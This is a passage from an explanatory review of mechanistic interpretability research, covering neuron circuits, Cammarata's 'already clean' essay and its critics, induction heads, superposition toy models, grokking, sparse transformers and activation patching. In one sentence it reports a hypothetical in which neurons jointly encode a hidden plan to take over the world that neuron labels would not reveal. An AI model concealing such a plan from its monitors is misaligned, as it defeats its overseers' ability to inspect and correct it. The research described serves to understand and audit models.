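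They used a grammar task. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, and checked that the preference for the right verb disappeared.

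About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders for two technical reasons. Researchers had measured an MLP's output after the layer had compressed its neurons back into the residual stream, which mixes them together. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before that step and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of estimating each neuron's contribution with RelP, which is more accurate and took one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

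In a second experiment, the researchers asked questions that required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and altering them could change the model's answer.

These results show that a few neurons can account for most of a model's behavior on a narrow task, but they do not guarantee that a person can say what each neuron means. Still, they remove one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders. A circuit built from autoencoder features, unlike a circuit of neurons, has to include an error term that nobody can interpret, because an autoencoder only approximates the original activations.

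### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Goodfire, the start-up where he now works. He claimed that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition, and that they could study networks directly without first untangling them. He called this a working hypothesis. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's labelling project, so he was largely arguing against conclusions he had helped to establish.

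He began with neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the images that excite it and concluded that they share a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also excite the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

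The extra cases strengthen the V-shape reading, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted the pool table. A V shape less obviously explains the cats' legs in the original description. Cammarata first wrote that this was a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. Head Topics reports that his revision of 30 October makes the more modest claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

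Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit that introduced many readers to superposition, in which InceptionV1 appears to spread its car feature over neurons that detect dogs. The original interpretation required later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination. He now says that no later neuron does so, that he only ever saw this one example, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

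His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, is that during training a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond to "iy" and "do it yourself", but not to "diy", would call it polysemantic.

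If superposition is the right explanation, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated features together, whereas under recursive generalisation its neurons should cover broader but still coherent categories. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second result, with one neuron for many kinds of car in a small network and separate neurons for specific cars in a larger one. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret when he used architectural improvements that have become common since 2014, compared with almost none in the original InceptionV1.

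This is the most informative evidence in the essay, because it tests a prediction instead of reinterpreting an old example. But it depends on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's participants had not found newer vision models easier to interpret than InceptionV1, though they judged different networks and lacked months of practice.

Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model. The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can be polysemantic in a network with no superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (0.8, −0.6). The directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. The converse problem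 arises in the residual stream. Far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions, so their outputs have to overlap even if each neuron responds to only one feature.

### Why 90% and 1.7% are not comparable

The figures that drew the most attention were for language models. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates in his essay that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He compared these estimates with the 1.7% from 2023, and many readers interpreted the difference as a fifty-fold improvement.

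The 2023 score measured how well an explanation predicted how strongly a neuron would fire at each token of a new text. The 2026 estimates record a judgement about whether the things that excite a neuron belong together. A neuron could easily do well on the second measure and badly on the first. For example, "fires for sea voyages, especially the Titanic" describes a single role, but predictions based on it may still be wrong about which words in a paragraph make the neuron fire strongly and which make it fire weakly.

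The unit being counted has also changed. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. If a neuron tracked insults at one pole and cookery at the other, Cammarata would count two poles that each track one thing, while a count of whole neurons would include one polysemantic neuron.

Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The gap is also too large to be chance, because the sampling margin of error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. But the standard and the tools both changed, and the two figures don't show how much each change contributed. Scoring new explanations of the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method would give a fair comparison.

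Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on his choices and says a single score should serve only as a rough guide. The main choice is how far to look beyond the strongest activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, so including weak activations increases the number of related things it detects. Someone also has to decide what counts as one thing. In *NeuronScope* (2026), an automated labelling system, AI agents break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and group the similar ones. They split one neuron's behaviour into a causal meaning and a prepositional one and explained each separately. Another reader might count those as one function with a variant.

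### Reactions to the essay

An anonymous OpenAI employee, quoted by Hindustan Times, thought the essay might "be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. But in his longer response, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he allowed that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

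Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul commented online that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were excited about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, thought it was fine. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

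The history of the neuron that links "iy" to "do it yourself" explains why the two ended up together, and Cammarata's evidence from training supports that history. But someone using the neuron to monitor a model needs to know what it detects now, and for that purpose it has at least two meanings. A determined reader can also find some link between almost any two things, so a high percentage proves less when the standard is loose. Some cases meet a stricter test, where the link does not depend on stretching a definition. Cammarata found a neuron that fired for words beginning with "pr", strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both turned out to contain "pr" words.

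Nanda's other objection, as reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a full picture. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. This objection is stronger than the one about definitions, because it would hold even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Cammarata, by contrast, expects the work to get easier as it progresses, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. Nobody has yet worked through an entire large language model this way.

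### The companion paper and the first outside tests

On 10 November, Goodfire published the essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one used for the 90% estimate. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

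They first tested whether weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. This partly justifies the focus on strong activations, which had been a matter of choice in the essay.

Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does, rather than whether its inputs look similar. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the rest. This answers part of Nanda's complaint, because the grouping no longer depends on whether a person sees a resemblance. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

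Finally, the researchers used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom related to the neuron's subject. A harder test resembled the one from 2023. The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values estimated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

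Goodfire sells interpretability research, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. It therefore has a commercial interest in these results, so support from elsewhere counts for more. On 23 November Jasmine Shone, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the Gospels. The software is John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel is John. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, and an existing automated description of those inputs did not mention John.

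Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out neurons that contribute one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to those facts.

On 28 November, a pseudonymous group outside the large laboratories posted less favourable results on LessWrong in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. In the companion paper's own model, the share kept under Goodfire's rule was about 18%, not 7.8%, once the group counted an always-active expert that Goodfire had left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity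 came from the router, which had sorted similar tokens together before the neurons received them. The group has not checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model and has reason to think it may not.

inneratom-ai left the 90% estimate itself to a later labelling study. Their main finding concerns size. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons was so much smaller because it only had to reproduce the choice between two forms of a verb. Anyone who wanted to account for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does in predicting a single token would have hundreds of thousands of active neurons to read, and would then have to work out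 how they combine.

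## Evidence from small models understood in full

Some researchers avoid the problem of scale by studying networks small enough to explain completely. When a transformer has one or two layers, or performs a single arithmetic task, a person can check each step of an explanation against the weights. A complete explanation shows that training can produce a particular mechanism. It also suggests what to look for in larger models, though it can't show that they work the same way.

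### Transformers without MLPs

Elhage and colleagues took this approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied transformers with at most two layers and left out the MLPs, which they had largely failed to understand. This was a drastic simplification, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Adding a layer of attention heads lets it use an earlier token as well. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head in a one-layer model amounts to two large tables. The first lists how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token, and the second lists how much each attended token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and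 make "mind" more likely to come next.

The tables also explain why the model makes a certain kind of mistake. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table covers all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has around 2.5 billion entries. They claimed to understand the one-layer model only as one might understand a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but there is too much for anyone to keep in their head.

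A second layer makes a more powerful algorithm possible, because its heads can use what the first layer has added to the residual stream. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position now contains the information that A came before it. When the model reaches the second A, a second-layer head matches it with that information, attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, such heads help the model complete "Dursley" once the name has appeared.

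To test this account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help it. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The published description of this tiny model was still incomplete, though. A software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads, and Olah later reported that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

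### Six arguments about induction heads

Language models predict text better when they have more of the preceding text, an effect researchers call in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued, from evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that induction heads produce most of this improvement in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average error on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. They studied 34 models at many points during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

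In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed the jump. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the timing doesn't prove induction heads caused it. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, and induction heads might be only one of the results.

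They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could blend information from the previous position into the position it was comparing. This marked the position as "preceded by A" without a separate head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" drew its most direct evidence from ablation, the removal of attention heads. In small models without MLPs, it found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. It considered the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where heads and MLPs may produce the effect together. It included no ablations of the full-scale models.

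For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had to rely on examples and similarities to small models. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated random tokens, the defining behavior of induction heads, but also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories. The known mechanism could plausibly do this if the heads compared meanings instead of exact tokens. Large models also went through the same changes during training as small ones.

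Olsson and colleagues rated how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
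| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| 4. The heads also match abstract patterns | Not applied | Not applied | Plausibility only |
| 5. The known mechanism should have this effect | Weak, mechanistic | Not applied | Not applied |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | Not applied | Not applied | Analogy only |

Later work supplied some of the missing ablations. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance on a task with synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence from fairly large models, but the task was artificial, so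 it doesn't show how much the heads contribute on ordinary text.

The 2022 measure also misses gains made early in a text, because it compares the 50th token with the 500th. After the jump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4, even though the larger model has an advantage that it gains mostly within the first ten tokens. The score also does not isolate the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

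Researchers have had more success explaining why induction heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task. They found that movement along only three dimensions of weight space accounts for the formation of an induction head, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

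### Two features in one dimension

Induction heads did nothing to explain polysemantic neurons. Superposition was one candidate, but nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network in which they could check for it, because they had chosen the features themselves. The network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover the original list:

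output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is the table of weights that compresses the list, and its transpose, Wᵀ, expands the compressed list. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between the output and x, and errors count for more on features that the researchers made more important.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If the weights are +1 and −1 and the bias is zero, the network stores the single number x₁ − x₂.

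| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored number | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because ReLU removes the false reading of −1 for the other. When both are active, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

Whether sharing a dimension reduces the error depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose each feature is active, with a value of 1, on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are then active on one input in 10,000. The squared error on that input is 2, so the average error is 0.0002. If the network instead used the dimension for the first feature alone, it would miss the second on one input in 100, for an average error of about 0.01, fifty times as large. If each feature were active on half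 of all inputs, sharing with these weights would give an average error of 0.5, while storing only the first feature and always outputting 0.5 for the second would give 0.25.

Trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. Given 20 features and five dimensions, a network whose features were always active stored only the five most important ones. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. A version without ReLU never stored more than five. Researchers still use the model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the case where all features are equally important, and describes a partial phase in which the stored features already overlap but the network still drops some features.

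These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the researchers made it useful by giving the models more features than dimensions and making those features rare. Cammarata questions whether real networks use superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats superposition as likely to carry over to real networks, but treats the geometric arrangements and the way they develop during training as much more uncertain.

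### Modular addition

The toy model stores features but hardly computes anything with them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that does compute. Using only examples, they trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13.

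A person could do this with a dial that has 113 marks. Turn it by 55 marks and then by 71, and it passes zero once and stops at 13. The trained network does much the same with sines and cosines. Take a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The embedding represents the first number, a, by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the second number, b, in the same way. Later parts of the network combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

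cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With k = 40, it scores −0.61, but some other wrong answers score high. The network adds the results for several frequencies, and only the correct answer gets the maximum at all of them.

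Nanda and colleagues traced this calculation through the weights and activations. They also tested it by ablation, removing chosen frequencies instead of whole neurons or heads. If the explanation is right, the network should still work with only the key frequencies and fail without them.

The same ablations showed how the algorithm had formed. Early in training, the network got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Only much later did its accuracy on unseen sums rise sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues applied two progress measures to the training run. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain, which measures how well the trigonometric algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the error when those frequencies are removed, which measures how well the network does without the algorithm. Both changed steadily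 before accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

The network had therefore been building the algorithm during the apparent standstill. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that memorised answers interfered with the algorithm like noise, and that test accuracy jumped as training removed them. In work that Barez and colleagues describe, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", falling from high test accuracy to low.

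This is probably the field's most complete explanation of a trained network, but Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had worked out how the finished network operated. Barez and colleagues note that this is typical. A developer therefore could not have used the measures as an early warning of an ability that nobody had yet explained. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks perform the same task with a different algorithm, which they called "Pizza" to contrast it with the "Clock" described above. Researchers have also given rival accounts of how networks learn related group operations.

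### Compressed computation

Researchers can also misread a toy model itself. After 2022, one open question was whether networks could compute with more features than they had neurons, as well as store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proved that they can. It gives a design for a network that computes, for each of many pairs of inputs, whether both are active. The number of neurons grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of pairs. But the design doesn't show that training would produce a similar network.

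In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a toy model that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, yet its error was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs correctly and ignored the rest. They called this compressed computation.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* offers a more mundane explanation. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs slightly, which had the same effect as adding an unintended mixture of inputs to the target answers. The network could lower its error by learning this mixture. The network's advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. The "probably" in the title is justified because a simpler method based only on the mixing reproduced the general pattern of errors but did not match the trained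 network.

The researchers could test their suspicion because the model was small enough for them to separate the two parts of the training objective. Such an accident would be much harder to notice and remove in a large language model.

### Transformers trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to produce simple mechanisms in models that do a more realistic task. They trained transformers to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for a model to spread a concept across many neurons.

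The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other component frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

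One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them). One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

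Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. A high enough average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When tested on new inputs, the full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

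Even these circuits are complete only for their tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data. The researchers could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each of the three circuits.

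For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and his colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way, though Gao defends complete understanding as a goal.

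Researchers have tried to connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, though both had only four layers.

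A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits in more capable models to be so large that people may need automated tools to read them. They also acknowledge that such models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

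## Evidence from interventions on a running model

Most language models are too large and too dense for anyone to check an explanation against the weights line by line. So researchers rely mainly on experiments in which they change an activation while the model is running and see how this affects the output.

Researchers came to demand experiments that intervene on a running model because finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. If layer 2 records that a word begins with a capital letter, the residual stream may still carry this information at layer 30, even if nothing after layer 3 uses it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing correlation with causation as the typical pitfall of probing.

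### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component by replacing its activation with another value. Researchers can use zero, but if a neuron's activation always stays close to 10, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero takes that constant away. Using the neuron's average over many inputs keeps the constant and removes only the variation. A third option, resampling, uses the component's activation from another, randomly chosen input, which, unlike an average, is a value the component really produces.

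In activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. For example, they might pair the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". They run the model on both prompts. Then they run the second, "corrupted" prompt again, with one component's activation copied from the first, "clean" run. If the measure is the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", then

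patching score = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

With invented numbers, the results for three attention heads might look like this:

| Run | Gap | Patching score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | −2 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head A from the clean run | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, head B from the clean run | −2 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head C from the clean run | −3.2 | −0.2 |

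Head A restores half of the difference, head B has no effect, and head C pushes the model further from the clean answer. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not a true proportion, as Barez and colleagues point out. It also becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted gaps are close together.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two experiments may give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run doesn't change it.

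### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences by naming the person who receives an object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, calls the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They built 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name higher than the other name in 99.3% of them. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

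Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only certain later components, while the others receive the original. The replacements came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer. This identified the heads that write the name to the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

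| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
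| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if researchers ablate the name movers |

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. ("S" stands for the subject, here John.)

The researchers also used evidence besides patching to infer these roles. For each of the three name movers, they calculated from the weights what the head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Altering the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the gap by at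 least 88% of the reduction from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads were therefore supplying a position, whereas earlier researchers had known them for predicting a repeated token.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria that later researchers have often reused. One of them, faithfulness, is whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. When they set the output of every head outside the circuit to its average, the gap was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

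A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after researchers ablate the same heads in both. This test can reveal a second mechanism that the circuit leaves out, because the full model would keep working when the circuit fails. The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some where the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by as much as 3.09, and they could not interpret most of these.

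A circuit is minimal if it needs all its heads. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size, though some heads contributed very little.

A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, but it was clearly less complete when the researchers removed random heads.

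The circuit also explains only part of the computation, because Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs in detail. The model could still do the task when any one MLP after the first was removed, but not when all of them were.

The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should make it answer wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

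### Automating the search

Other researchers soon explained more tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a four-layer model fills in the documentation of a Python function. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the common procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They decide whether to analyse the model as heads, neurons or something else, then patch repeatedly to remove everything the behaviour does not depend on.

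Conmy, who had also worked on the IOI circuit, and his colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Starting from the output, it replaces the value passing along one edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It then moves on to the next one. In the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and those edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

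ACDC was much less reliable on other tasks. It often missed the negative name movers, because a search for components that improve performance will discard those that reduce it. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges affected the result. Conmy and colleagues also tried it on two tiny transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so the algorithm was known in advance. ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Many researchers consider zeros the cruder replacement, so this result suggests that no single choice is best for every network.

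Matching a circuit found by hand is also weak evidence that a circuit-finding method works. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits, such as the published IOI circuit with its 1,041 edges, probably include some irrelevant edges and omit some important ones.

ACDC is also slow because it reruns the model for every edge it tests. A later method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, so it can miss effects that depend on several components at once, as Barez and colleagues note.

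### Causal scrubbing and why few people used it

Researchers at Redwood Research, where the IOI project had taken place, wanted a stricter test that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues there published *Causal Scrubbing*, which requires researchers to express their explanation as a small diagram of a computation and match each step to a part of the model. The test then makes all the replacements the explanation permits at the same time and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

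Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and nothing uses the third. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and may replace the third number with any other. If A instead records how large the first number is, and the model uses this, the model's performance will drop.

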